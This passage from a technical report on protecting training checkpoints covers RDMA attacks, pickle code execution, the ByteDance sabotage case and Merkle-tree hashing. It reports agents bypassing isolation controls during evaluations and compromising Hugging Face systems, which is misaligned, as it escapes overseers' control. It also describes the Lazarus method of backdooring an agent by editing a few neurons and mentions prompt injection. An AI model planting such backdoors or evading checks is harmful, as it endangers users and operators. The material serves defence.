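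A digest can show whether a shard has been altered even if only one copy survives. Machine A's training process hashes its shard before sending it to B and stores the digest somewhere B can't write. When A's replacement gets the shard from B, a matching digest shows that it is the one A sent. With one 32-byte digest per GPU, the digests for the whole example checkpoint take 524 KB, about a ten-millionth of the space a third copy would need.

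### The objection that B can already corrupt training

Checking replicas arguably matters little, because a compromised machine can already damage the model in ways that these checks don't prevent. In synchronous training, B contributes to every step, so it can send false gradients. It can also change its own part of the weights directly in GPU memory.

The objection is correct for B's own shard, but a replica also gives B write access to A's shard. By editing the replica, B can set a weight in A's shard to any value at once. Without a replica, B can influence A's weights only through training, where the optimizer limits the size of each step. At the peak learning rate of the Llama 3 run, Adam would need roughly 1,250 steps in the same direction to move a weight by 0.1. B's gradients would also be mixed with those of other machines, many of which would push the other way.

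Edits to a replica are also harder to trace than a false gradient. Google's *Gemini* report describes finding faulty chips by repeating computations exactly and checking whether the results differ. Such a test could reveal a false gradient, since an honest machine repeating B's work would get a different answer. A change to a replica happens between steps, so every later step is a correct computation from a false starting point, and repeating those steps would give the same results. To find the change, investigators would have to start from an earlier clean checkpoint, repeat the training up to the step that the job resumed from, and compare the two states. A large change might still cause a jump in the prediction error, but a small one might not.

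An attacker may not need to control B's training process to change a replica. The memory daemon can write to it, and so can anyone who takes over the daemon through the network. On Google's system, the files stay on the RAM disk after the job's pods are gone. The objection is strongest for an intruder who fully controls many machines, since that intruder has easier ways to alter the model. It is much weaker for someone who has access only to a storage service or a neighboring job.

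### Remote direct memory access

Training clusters move data between machines with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor or operating system. The receiving program first registers a region of memory, and its network card issues a key for that region. According to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025), anyone with a valid key and the right address can read or write the region without further authentication.

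Inavolu and Hasan (2026), in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*, list checkpoints among the AI data sent over RDMA. They point out that RDMA bypasses the operating system's kernel and the usual encryption software, so the data crosses the network unencrypted unless the hardware encrypts it.

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that the built-in protections of common RDMA systems don't stop attackers on the network or on connected machines. The researchers impersonated a connection, inserted packets into it and accessed memory without authorization. Some of the weaknesses made secrets easy to guess. Taranov and Rothenberger's published test code covers keys with too little randomness and connection numbers that increase in sequence. They also list the use of a single protection domain for all connections as a flaw. A protection domain determines which connections can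 use which memory regions, so if all connections share one, a key stolen from one connection also works on the others.

Inserting packets with the *ReDMArk* tools required administrator rights. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) described a way for an ordinary user to do it from the same machine as the victim. An RDMA packet contains the number of the receiving connection but not the number of the sending one, and the tested network cards allowed a second program to open a connection to the same destination. The receiver therefore couldn't distinguish the attacker's packets from the victim's. The attack worked even when IPsec, a standard encryption system, protected the link, because the attacker could send through the same encrypted channel.

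Taranov and colleagues used their attack to read and alter data on network-attached disks, and argue that it works against other RDMA programs too. Neither study attacked a training checkpoint, but the underlying weaknesses are still a concern. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which presents a design for a more capable network card, again describes RDMA's keys and sequence checks as insufficient.

An RDMA write would also leave little evidence, because B's processor takes no part in it and software on B therefore has nothing to log. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* lists "unauditable data-accesses" among RDMA's problems.

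The system's design determines how much of a replica is exposed to remote writes. Gemini receives data in a 128 MB buffer on the GPU and then moves it to host memory, so the finished replica doesn't have to be in a registered region. A system that wrote directly into the replica would leave all 2.77 GB exposed until it deregistered the memory.

### Protecting replicas

The most basic protection is a network that only the job's machines can reach. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* warns that the library's communication functions don't check authorization, send data unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. Anyone who can reach them over the network can run code with the training user's privileges, which is worse than being able to edit a replica.

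HyperPod's checkpointing service opens nine ports on every machine: TCP port 9200 and UDP ports 9209, 9210, 9219, 9220, 9229, 9230, 9239 and 9240. According to AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing*, SageMaker restricts access to them by default, and AWS recommends keeping the restrictions. (The same page warns that write access to the S3 bucket could allow an attacker to run code in the cluster.)

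Authenticated transfer protects the data on its way from A to B. Inavolu and Hasan run MACsec, an encryption standard for Ethernet links, in the network hardware. sRDMA, an earlier protocol by Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, has the network cards authenticate and encrypt RDMA messages with symmetric keys. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) describes Bedrock, which uses programmable switches that forward packets only between registered parties. All three can stop an outsider from changing a shard in transit, but none prevents B from changing it after it arrives.

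Limits on RDMA reduce the number of programs that can write to a replica. The object-storage study recommends a separate protection domain for each customer and keys that expire quickly and cover only a small region. For replicas, the software could register memory for the transfer and cancel the registration when the transfer ends.

Other jobs on the same machine should also have no access to the replica's memory, its RAM disk or the job's network card. Large runs usually occupy whole machines, but smaller ones may share them. In Kubernetes, programs can share a network card directly, or the card can be split into several virtual cards, one for each job. The *NeVerMore* attack assumes that the attacker and victim are not separated in this way. *MTRDMA* (2026) limits how many connections and memory regions each customer can create, so that one customer can't slow down the rest, but it doesn't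 check who wrote what.

Guides and papers on these systems mostly concern speed and availability:

| System | What can supply a lost shard | Protection described |
|---|---|---|
| HyperPod tiered checkpointing | Memory on adjacent machines, S3 | Network ports restricted by default, advice on access to the S3 bucket |
| Google multi-tier checkpointing | One or more peers, Cloud Storage | Machines with identical data check each other, permissions on the bucket |
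| NVIDIA local checkpointing | Other ranks in the clique | None |
| Gemini, by Wang and colleagues | Other machines in the group, shared storage | None |
| TierCheck | A neighbor in the same rack, shared storage | A commit marker for stored checkpoints, which detects incomplete uploads but not changes |
| Leto | The state manager and parity data on the same machine | Parity against memory faults, but nothing against deliberate changes |

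None of these descriptions includes a digest kept outside the peer, the one protection that still works if B is compromised. An operator can add one by having each rank hash its shard before replication and send the digest to a store that the training machines can't overwrite. Each entry should include the run, rank and step, because otherwise B could supply an old shard, or another rank's, with a digest that was once valid. The entries also need authentication, which a signed manifest can provide. In a system like TierCheck, the compressed gradients need digests too, since recovery applies them to the weights.

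The replacement machine should copy the shard from B into its own memory, hash it there and load that same copy, so that any change on B after the check doesn't affect the data it loads.

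## Who could alter a checkpoint and what the alteration would do

Many people and programs can change some copy of a checkpoint, often because they still have permissions they no longer need. An attacker who alters a copy can insert code that runs when the checkpoint is loaded, which gives them control of the training machines, or change the stored numbers, which changes the model.

### People and programs with write access

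Researchers are usually the largest group of people who can alter a checkpoint. A research team tends to share a project directory, and sometimes a storage key, because its members resume and compare one another's runs. This lets anyone on the team overwrite anyone else's checkpoints. If several people use the same key, the storage logs record which key changed a file but not who used it.

The training job runs under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The account needs to create new checkpoints but rarely needs to change old ones, and ordinary write permission allows both. Anyone who can get code into the job, including the maintainer of a software package it imports, can use the account's permissions.

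Administrators have broader access. A storage administrator can replace a file or restore an old version of it. A cluster administrator can read a running job's credentials, start another job under the same account or change what is in a machine's memory. Cloud providers have similar power over the machines and disks they own. A bucket policy can't keep them out, because their own software enforces it. A customer could check the data with a signature instead, but if the provider also owns the training machines, the signing key may be on the provider's hardware.

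Other jobs on the same machine normally can't reach the run's files unless they share its user account, mount the same local disk or have administrator rights. These conditions are more common on small research clusters than in the largest runs.

AI agents could also alter checkpoints. An agent that starts, monitors or repairs training jobs needs the same credentials as an engineer doing that work. It could damage a checkpoint by mistake, for example by deleting files to free disk space. An outsider could also hide instructions in a log file or web page that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. Agents have also bypassed technical limits during tests. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi et al., 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents bypassed isolation controls during security evaluations with some safeguards disabled, and compromised parts of the production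 systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An agent that only has to read training logs therefore shouldn't have credentials that let it write checkpoints, especially if the model in training is its own successor.

### How intruders get access

An intruder starts with none of these permissions and has to steal credentials that grant them. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks on machine-learning systems that IBM's X-Force Red team carried out for clients as security tests. It lists file shares, internal wikis, workstations and public code sites among the common places to find credentials.

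In one scenario, the testers took over a data scientist's workstation and used it to reach a notebook, a document that mixes code and results. The notebook contained the plain-text password for a server that tracks models. In another, they found an access token on a file share and used it to edit a code repository. The training environment ran the edited code, which gave them control of a cloud machine. Hawkins notes that such machines often keep credentials for other systems in environment variables.

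In the scenario closest to checkpoint tampering, testers on Amazon's SageMaker replaced a stored model with one that ran their own code. They needed full access to S3 but only read access to SageMaker, so a review of the SageMaker permissions alone would have shown an account that couldn't change anything. The file was a registered model rather than a checkpoint for resuming a run, but a resuming job also loads whatever file is in the expected place. A list of people who can change a model should therefore start with the storage permissions.

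An attacker can sometimes supply a false checkpoint without stealing credentials. AWS advises users of HyperPod's tiered checkpointing to choose bucket names carefully "to avoid potential bucket hijacking". S3 bucket names have traditionally been unique across all customers, and a name can become available again after its owner deletes the bucket. If a team deletes an old checkpoint bucket but leaves its name in a configuration file, an attacker could create a new bucket with that name and open it to everyone. The next job to use the old configuration might save its checkpoints there and, after a failure, load whatever the attacker had put in their place. An attacker could also guess a name that a company is likely to use and register it first.

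S3 lets a program specify which account should own the bucket, and rejects the request if a different account owns it. Teams can also keep their old buckets, even empty ones, so nobody else can take the names.

### The ByteDance case

In the best-known allegation of sabotage inside an AI company, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance said the intern had worked in its commercial technology team. The company denied any effect on its online business, commercial projects or large models, and called rumors of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated".

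In November, Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that ByteDance was suing the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in a Beijing court. They cited a state-owned newspaper's account of an internal memo that accused Tian of sabotaging the team's training by manipulating code and making unauthorized modifications. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company also wanted a public apology. It said Tian tampered with the code in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. None of these reports mentions tampering with checkpoints.

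That allegation came from an anonymous post, apparently written by colleagues, that circulated in October 2024. Its writers alleged that Tian had opened login backdoors through checkpoints, altered colleagues' model weights, and modified PyTorch's code for random seeds, optimizers and data loading. They also claimed that Tian had attended the daily meetings about the failures and adapted the attacks to what colleagues suggested there. They didn't explain how the checkpoint backdoors worked.

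Two years later, Tian gave his own account on a podcast, and former colleagues responded with a public report, five of them under their real names. *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), covers both versions. Tian said he had stopped or stalled one colleague's jobs about five times in ten days because that colleague had been shutting down other people's jobs. He admitted breaking the rules but rejected the word "poisoning".

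The former colleagues said the sabotage ran from March to the end of July 2024. They alleged that Tian had added noise to the weights of a text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns a written description into numbers. They also said he had reversed an optimizer so that training increased the error, doubled the size of the training steps while the logs showed normal values, and left a backdoor on a shared disk that accepted remote commands.

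The alleged change to the encoder is the closest to tampering with a stored checkpoint. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, relays the former colleagues' account. They said that training kept failing until the project's author downloaded the encoder again from Hugging Face, and that they later found someone had altered the copy in a shared directory. The report stresses that these are one side's allegations. If they are true, comparing the shared copy with the published one would have revealed the change, but no check on stored weights would have caught the alleged changes to PyTorch's code.

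The court of first instance found a breach of contract and ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, one-sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had claimed. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site ifeng. A ruling on breach of contract doesn't establish which of the technical allegations are true.

### Code that runs during loading

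Python programs often save data in the language's built-in pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects. Some of these look up a function by name and call it, which lets pickle rebuild almost any object a programmer has defined. They also let whoever writes the file choose which function the loading program calls. That function runs during loading, with all the permissions of the training job, before the software can check the shapes or values of the weights.

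HyperPod reads checkpoints from S3 with pickle, so someone who can write to the bucket could run code on the training machines without having an account on any of them. AWS therefore warns that an S3 bucket used for tiered checkpointing "becomes part of your cluster's trust boundary", which is the set of machines, accounts and stores that the system has to trust. AWS recommends giving access to the bucket only to users and roles that belong to the training cluster, and logging that access.

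An attacker who can run code in the job can do more than supply a single false checkpoint. The code could copy the job's credentials or change the weights directly in GPU memory. If the job signs its own checkpoints, it would then sign the altered weights too.

PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting restricts its checkpoint loader to a limited set of types and functions. Even this restricted loader had a flaw, CVE-2026-24747. According to the flaw's official record, MITRE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0 and potentially run code. The flaw became public on January 27, 2026, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Three days later, an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation.

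According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the loader did not check that an operation meant for dictionaries was applied only to dictionaries, or that a file contained the number of values it declared.

The severity score takes into account that someone has to load the malicious file. That requirement offers little protection in a training cluster, where software loads the latest checkpoint automatically after each failure.

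Upgrading PyTorch fixes the flaw in the restricted loader but doesn't help with files that bypass it. One such file is the commit marker, `.metadata`, which PyTorch reads with pickle. If every rank reads it when the job resumes, altering this one small file could run code on all 2,048 machines in the example, even if the 5.67 TB of numbers were intact. Protecting only the large shards would not prevent this.

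Tensor-only formats avoid the problem by storing only arrays of numbers. A file in safetensors, a widely used one, has a header with the name, type, shape and position of each array, followed by the raw numbers. The file has no instructions for calling functions, so reading it shouldn't run any code unless the reading software has a bug. But a training checkpoint also contains items that aren't arrays, such as the configuration and the state of the data loader, and some software may still save those with pickle. A tensor-only format also accepts any value for a weight, so it doesn't prevent tampering with the model.

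### Backdoors from a few changed neurons

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. Attackers have usually planted backdoors by training a model on poisoned examples, though some earlier studies edited weights directly. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft showed that changing fewer than ten neurons can be enough to control an AI agent. Their method, Lazarus, makes the model write a command the attacker has chosen, which the agent's software then runs.

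The method uses the last feed-forward layer, a part of the network that processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Each neuron in the layer receives the model's internal state $h$, a long list of numbers, and adds the following to the layer's output:

$$\mathrm{silu}(w^g \cdot h)\,(w^u \cdot h)\,w^d$$

The incoming weights $w^g$ and $w^u$ determine when the neuron is active, and the outgoing weights $w^d$ determine what it adds. Silu is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones, so it works like a gate.

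Lazarus gives new weights to neurons that can be switched off with almost no effect on the model's answers to normal text. Each of these neurons then becomes active only after the trigger and the earlier tokens of the command, and makes the command's next token much more likely. A command therefore needs about one neuron per token. Lazarus can calculate the new weights directly and then, optionally, refine them with a few hundred training steps that leave the rest of the model unchanged.

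Zeng and colleagues tested Lazarus on three models with a harmless command that prints a marker. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the layer, using 23 sample sessions. The edited model predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of those without it. In Qwen3.6-27B, they changed six neurons, and the model predicted the full command in 51% of test sessions with the trigger when they used 23 sample sessions and in 83.7% when they used 2,393.

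For most of these figures, the researchers checked what the model would predict at each point in a recorded session. When Nemotron wrote freely, it produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). In one setup, the command also appeared in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. These rates measure how often the model produced the command, and a complete attack would also depend on what the agent has permission to do.

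Ordinary tests would probably miss the change. The edited Qwen models kept most of their scores on mathematics problems. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, they solved 37 of 88 tasks instead of 41. With one attempt per task, that gap could be chance. The edit is also small relative to the checkpoint. In a model with the dimensions of the largest Llama 3, seven neurons of this type have about 344,000 weights in total, fewer than one in a million of the model's weights.

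Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026. Zeng and colleagues conclude that coding assistants can make attacks on model weights easier to develop. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. The company notes, however, that attackers could get the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system.

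The new neurons do leave traces, such as unusually large outgoing weights. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that caught 32 of 35 edited models in a test and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). At that rate, it would raise about 50 false alarms on the 523 checkpoints of the run that Lablup studied. The actual number could be very different, because the detector's clean examples were released models, not checkpoints from the middle of training. The detector also learned from edits made with Lazarus, so it might miss an attacker who used another method.

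The researchers also had AI models inspect each file without a clean copy for comparison. GPT-6 Astra recognized 73% of the edited models but gave no verdict on nearly all the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 56% of the edited models and wrongly called 41% clean.

In a Microsoft blog post that Pogorelec quotes, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, explains that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the originals. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model, because normal fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while Lazarus changes a few by a lot. This comparison is harder to interpret during a training run, because thousands of steps may separate one checkpoint from the next and nearly every weight will have changed legitimately. A better reference is the state that the job saved at the same step, which the loaded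 copy should match exactly.

### Whether a backdoor survives further training

Unlike a backdoor in a finished model, one in a checkpoint from the middle of a run may have to survive months of training. In their main experiments, Zeng and colleagues tested the edited models without training them further, so the results don't show whether Lazarus would survive further training.

The best evidence on whether an alteration would persist through later training comes from backdoors that researchers planted through training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites research by Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove hidden behavior. Zeng and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, who put poisoned text into pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language. The resulting backdoors made agents execute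 commands and survived clean post-training, which turns the model into an assistant. Both findings suggest that an alteration made near the end of pretraining could persist. They are weaker evidence about one made near the beginning, because it would also have to survive the rest of pretraining, which usually takes far more steps than post-training.

It is hard to predict whether a backdoor like Lazarus would survive further training. The changed neurons are almost inactive on normal text, so they receive very small gradients. Adam can still change their weights by steps of normal size, because it divides the average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size. Many runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would gradually weaken the edit. Changes in earlier layers could also alter the internal state that the neurons use to detect the trigger.

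Less training follows a later checkpoint, so there is less that could undo an alteration, and the learning rate is usually lower by then. An attacker who wanted a backdoor to last would therefore have good reason to target the final part of the run. The final checkpoint needs particular care because developers usually export the model from it.

One existing defense removes neurons that are inactive on normal data and then trains the model further. Zeng and colleagues say that the neurons chosen by Lazarus are natural candidates for removal, but they haven't shown that the defense would eliminate the backdoor.

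### Sabotage without a backdoor

Some attackers may only want to waste a competitor's time or make the model worse. They could do this by changing the optimizer state and leaving the weights alone. There seems to be no published experiment measuring the damage from deliberately altering a large language model's saved optimizer state, but Adam's formulas give an idea of the likely effects.

Old values fade quickly from the running average of the gradient, $m$. With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a false value shrinks to a hundredth of its size in 44 steps. But it moves the weights during those steps, and they don't automatically move back. A large false value is therefore a delayed change to the weights, and someone who checked only the weights when the run resumed would miss it.

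The running average of the squared gradient, $v$, controls the size of the steps. If an attacker set it to zero late in training, the first step for a weight with a steady gradient would be too large by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}$$

This is about 4.5 for $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 32 for $\beta_2 = 0.999$. If the attacker instead made $v$ a million times too large, the weight would almost stop changing. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the false value would take about 270 steps to fade to the normal level. A run might recover from a brief disturbance like this, as runs do from some accidental hardware errors, but a series of altered checkpoints could waste a lot of computing time.

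An attacker could also alter smaller items in the checkpoint, such as the step number and the data position. An attacker who knew the order of the data could move the position forward so that the run skipped a particular block of text, for example one in a single language. No one seems to have tested this type of tampering directly either, and its effect would depend on how much the run skipped and whether similar text appeared elsewhere in the data.

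Changing the random-number state could also make a problem harder to investigate. In the ByteDance case, the former colleagues alleged that Tian had made data shuffling depend on the current time, so that nobody could reproduce a failure by rerunning the job. They said staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause and made no breakthrough until July 30, 2024.

Sabotage can pass for a hardware fault because large runs have so many real ones. Salpekar and colleagues needed hours to days to investigate each case of suspected silent corruption, even though no one was trying to mislead them. Comparing the loaded state with the saved state can narrow the search. A difference means that something changed the checkpoint after the save. If the two match, investigators can rule out the stored copy and look at the hardware, code and training data.

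## Identifying each file by a hash of its contents

A job can use digests to check that the checkpoint it loads is the one it saved. Content addressing also uses each file's digest as its name, so a program requests data by its contents instead of its location. The version-control system Git stores source code this way.

### From chunks to one digest

When a rank saves its shard, the software cuts the data into chunks and hashes each one. It hashes the resulting digests together in pairs and repeats this until a single digest, called the root, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. The roots of all the shards combine in the same way into one root for the checkpoint. The software stores each file under its digest and writes the digests and the root into a manifest, which lists everything in the checkpoint. A restarting job reads the manifest, requests each file by digest, hashes what arrives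 and rejects any file whose hash differs from its name.

Naming each file by its hash protects against tampering only if the loader hashes the file and compares the result with the name. An attacker can store altered data under the old name, and a loader that skips this check will accept it.

A loader that hashes the file can safely fetch it from anywhere, including a peer's memory or a bucket that many people can write to. Naming files by digest also prevents some accidental overwrites, because a changed file gets a new name.

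Suppose a small checkpoint has four shards, and someone changes one weight in shard C after the save. The four-character digests here are invented, and real SHA-256 digests have 64 characters when written in hexadecimal.

| Part of the tree | Input to the hash | Digest at the save | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard A | A's data | 3f1a | 3f1a |
| Shard B | B's data | 90c2 | 90c2 |
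| Shard C | C's data | 5de7 | **08f3** |
| Shard D | D's data | b846 | b846 |
| Pair AB | Digests of A and B | 71d0 | 71d0 |
| Pair CD | Digests of C and D | e29b | **66be** |
| Root | Digests of AB and CD | 4ac5 | **d917** |

The new root shows that something changed. To find it, the software compares the two digests below the root with their earlier values. AB matches but CD doesn't, so the software checks the digests below CD. There, D matches but C doesn't, so C is the altered shard. Because the search follows a single branch, finding one altered shard among the example's 16,384 takes at most 28 comparisons.

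A machine can also verify its own shard without reading the others. To check C, it needs C's data and two digests, b846 for shard D and 71d0 for pair AB. It uses these to compute the digest of CD and then the root. With 16,384 shards, it would need 14 digests, or 448 bytes. These can come from an untrusted source, because a false one would produce the wrong root. Only the root it compares against has to come from somewhere the attacker can't write to.

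The tree also has to hash data and digests differently, or an attacker could present two joined digests as a chunk of the file. *BLAKE3* (O'Connor, Aumasson and colleagues, 2020) describes a hash function with a built-in Merkle tree, which marks inner nodes with a flag and numbers the chunks. Each chunk is 1,024 bytes, so one GPU's 346 MB shard would have about 338,000 chunks.

### What the manifest has to list

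Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest for finished models in which each entry pairs a file's path with its digest. A training checkpoint's manifest also needs entries for the small files, including the data position, the random-number state and PyTorch's `.metadata`, because altering any of these can do damage even if every shard is intact. The loader should refuse any file that the manifest doesn't list.

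A manifest can also prevent a checkpoint from mixing shards from different saves. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) criticizes checkpointing systems for treating shards as a consistent checkpoint once they have all reached storage. If the manifest records the run, the step and every rank's digest, nobody can substitute a shard from an earlier step without changing the root.

### Checksums that storage services calculate

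Object stores already calculate checksums. According to AWS's *Checking object integrity for data uploads in Amazon S3*, a program can send a checksum with its data, and S3 computes its own and rejects the upload if the two differ. If the program sends none, S3 calculates one with the CRC64NVME algorithm. S3 stores the checksum in the object's metadata, so programs can check later downloads against it.

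AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports five additional checksum algorithms* (2026) brought the number of choices to ten. The speeds in the table come from Classmethod's *I Benchmarked Amazon S3's New Checksum Algorithm*, which tested current Intel, AMD and Amazon server processors on a single thread. (A thread is a sequence of work that one processor core carries out.)

| Algorithm | Type | Speed (GB/s) | Whole-file value after an upload in parts |
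|---|---|---|---|
| CRC32 | Error detection | 1.0–1.7 | Yes |
| CRC32C, CRC64NVME | Error detection | Not measured | Yes |
| XXHash64 | Fast hash, not cryptographic | 7.0–22.0 | No |
| XXHash3, XXHash128 | Fast hash, not cryptographic | 14.8–36.8 | No |
| MD5 | Cryptographic, broken | 0.6–0.9 | No |
| SHA-1 | Cryptographic, broken | Not measured | No |
| SHA-256 | Cryptographic | 1.7–2.1 | No |
| SHA-512 | Cryptographic | 0.8–1.2 | No |

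MD5 and SHA-1 are considered broken because researchers have created pairs of different files with the same digest. In those attacks, the attacker has to prepare both files in advance and can't match a shard that a job has already saved. But SHA-256 was at least twice as fast as MD5 on all three processors, so there is little reason to rely on that limitation.

S3's stored checksum doesn't protect against tampering, even if it uses SHA-256. It catches a flipped bit on a disk, but if an attacker with write credentials uploads a false shard, S3 stores a correct SHA-256 value for that shard and the next download passes the check. AWS's *Checking object integrity in Amazon S3* says customers can request a new checksum for any stored object, but that would also be computed from the data there now. Classmethod therefore credits access permissions and locked storage, not checksums, with protecting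 S3 data against tampering.

The stored value is more useful if the operator keeps a trusted manifest elsewhere. Comparing the two can reveal an altered shard before anyone downloads it, as long as S3 reports the stored value accurately. The job still has to hash the copy it loads.

Uploads in parts complicate this comparison. Upload tools often split large files, and S3 then stores a checksum of the parts' checksums for every algorithm in the table except the CRCs. The result depends on where the parts begin and end, so copying the object can change it even though the data stays the same. Classmethod's *I checked the ETag and SHA-256 of a file uploaded to S3* points out that nobody can recover the whole file's SHA-256 digest from this combined value. The manifest should therefore contain digests the job calculated from its own data. Programs also have to name the algorithm when they start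 the upload. Otherwise, according to AWS, S3 accepts the final checksum for SHA-256 and several other algorithms without validating or storing it.

### The cost of hashing

At an assumed 2 GB/s, one thread would need about 47 minutes to hash 5.67 TB. But each of the 2,048 machines already holds its own 2.77 GB, which one thread per machine could hash in about 1.4 seconds. If a machine's eight training processes each hash their own shard in parallel, the time falls to less than 0.2 seconds.

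The assumed speed is realistic for SHA-256 on current servers. At Classmethod's measured speeds, hashing the whole checkpoint on one thread would take 45 to 56 minutes, and hashing one machine's share would take 1.3 to 1.6 seconds.

BLAKE3 can be much faster than SHA-256, but how much depends on the processor. O'Connor and colleagues measured it at 12 times the speed of SHA-256 on a 2019 Intel server chip. Many newer processors have dedicated instructions for SHA-256, which narrow the gap. Reichardt lists speeds on a laptop chip with and without the SHA-256 instructions in *zfs_chksum.c*, part of the ZFS file system's source code. AVX2 and AVX-512, by contrast, are general instructions that process several numbers at once.

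| Hash and instructions | Speed (GB/s) | 5.67 TB on one thread | 2.77 GB on one thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 with AVX2 | 0.41 | 3.8 hours | 6.7 s |
| SHA-256 with dedicated instructions | 1.29 | 73 minutes | 2.1 s |
| BLAKE3 with AVX2 | 3.25 | 29 minutes | 0.85 s |
| BLAKE3 with AVX-512 | 5.25 | 18 minutes | 0.53 s |

On this chip, the dedicated instructions cut BLAKE3's greatest lead from about 13 times to 4. eBACS, an academic project that benchmarks cryptographic software, found a lead of only about 20% on an AMD server chip and nearly the same on a recent Intel laptop chip. eBACS may have used a slower version of BLAKE3, since BLAKE3 was also only a third faster in Reichardt's figures with older instructions.

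BLAKE3 is most useful when one machine has to hash a very large file, because its tree structure lets many cores share the work. In O'Connor and colleagues' tests, speed rose almost in proportion to the number of threads up to 16, and then memory bandwidth became the limit. SHA-256 processes a file from start to end on one core, but that matters little when a checkpoint is split into 16,384 shards that can be hashed in parallel.

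Hashing competes for CPU time with the processes that supply the GPUs with training data. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of two language models, describes a helper process that fetches batches of data and a main process that copies them to the GPU. The checkpoint writer and any program that sends replicas to other machines also need CPU time. If hashing delayed the next batch, the GPUs would sit idle.

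Classmethod saw a sign of this competition when it uploaded files from a small server with one physical core. With some algorithms, the speed fell to 141 MB/s, though disk and network limits may have contributed. On larger servers, uploads ran at about 350 to 510 MB/s with every algorithm, because the network and the upload software took most of the time. Training machines have many more cores. Even if the example job paused for 0.2 seconds every four minutes to hash its shards, it would lose less than 0.1% of its training time.

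GPUs can also do the hashing. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashed models directly in GPU memory at up to 269 times the speed of a CPU using SHA-3, for which the CPU had no dedicated instructions. With SHA-256 on the same GPU, the greatest gain was about 30 times. One method copies the whole model into a continuous block of memory before hashing, which doubles the memory needed. Another hashes the weights in place and needed only 54 MB extra for an 8.6 GB model.

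The security benefit of hashing on the GPU may matter more than the speed. A digest computed in GPU memory would reveal a change made in the host buffer before the background writer finished. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, likewise argue that checking on the CPU and computing on the GPU leaves a gap in which data can change. They estimate that SHA-256 takes several minutes for a 100 GB model on a CPU, but at Classmethod's speeds it would take about one minute. However, hashing on the GPU takes time from training, and Gan and Ghodsi tested models of at most 1.6 billion parameters.

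### Hashing files or tensors

Any standard tool can calculate a file digest, which covers every byte, including headers and other data outside the weights. But the digest depends on how the model is divided into files. If a job saves 16,384 shards, resumes on 8,192 GPUs and immediately saves again, the new files all have different digests even though no weight has changed. The loader can still check the old files before reading them, but file digests can't show that the new checkpoint contains the same state.

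This situation is common enough that developers have built software for it. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* names ByteCheckpoint, whose saved format doesn't depend on how the job divides the model, and Universal Checkpointing, which lets a run continue with the model divided differently.

A tensor is an array of numbers, such as the weight matrix of one layer. It keeps its name and values however the job splits it, so its digest stays the same when the job moves from 16,384 GPUs to 8,192. The digests match only if everyone converts the numbers to bytes in exactly the same way. For example, a matrix with the rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 when read row by row and 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6 when read column by column, and the two sequences have different digests. Processors can also store the four bytes of a 32-bit number in either direction, which affects the digest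 too.

The hash should also cover each tensor's number type and shape, because the same bytes could represent a two-by-three matrix or a three-by-two one. The manifest must also link each digest to its tensor's name, or an attacker could swap two tensors of the same type and shape.

In a large job, each tensor may be split across several GPUs, and collecting the pieces just to hash them would be slow. The software can instead divide each tensor into numbered blocks and have each GPU hash the blocks it holds. A Merkle tree built from these hashes has the same root for any number of GPUs, as long as the job splits tensors only at block boundaries.

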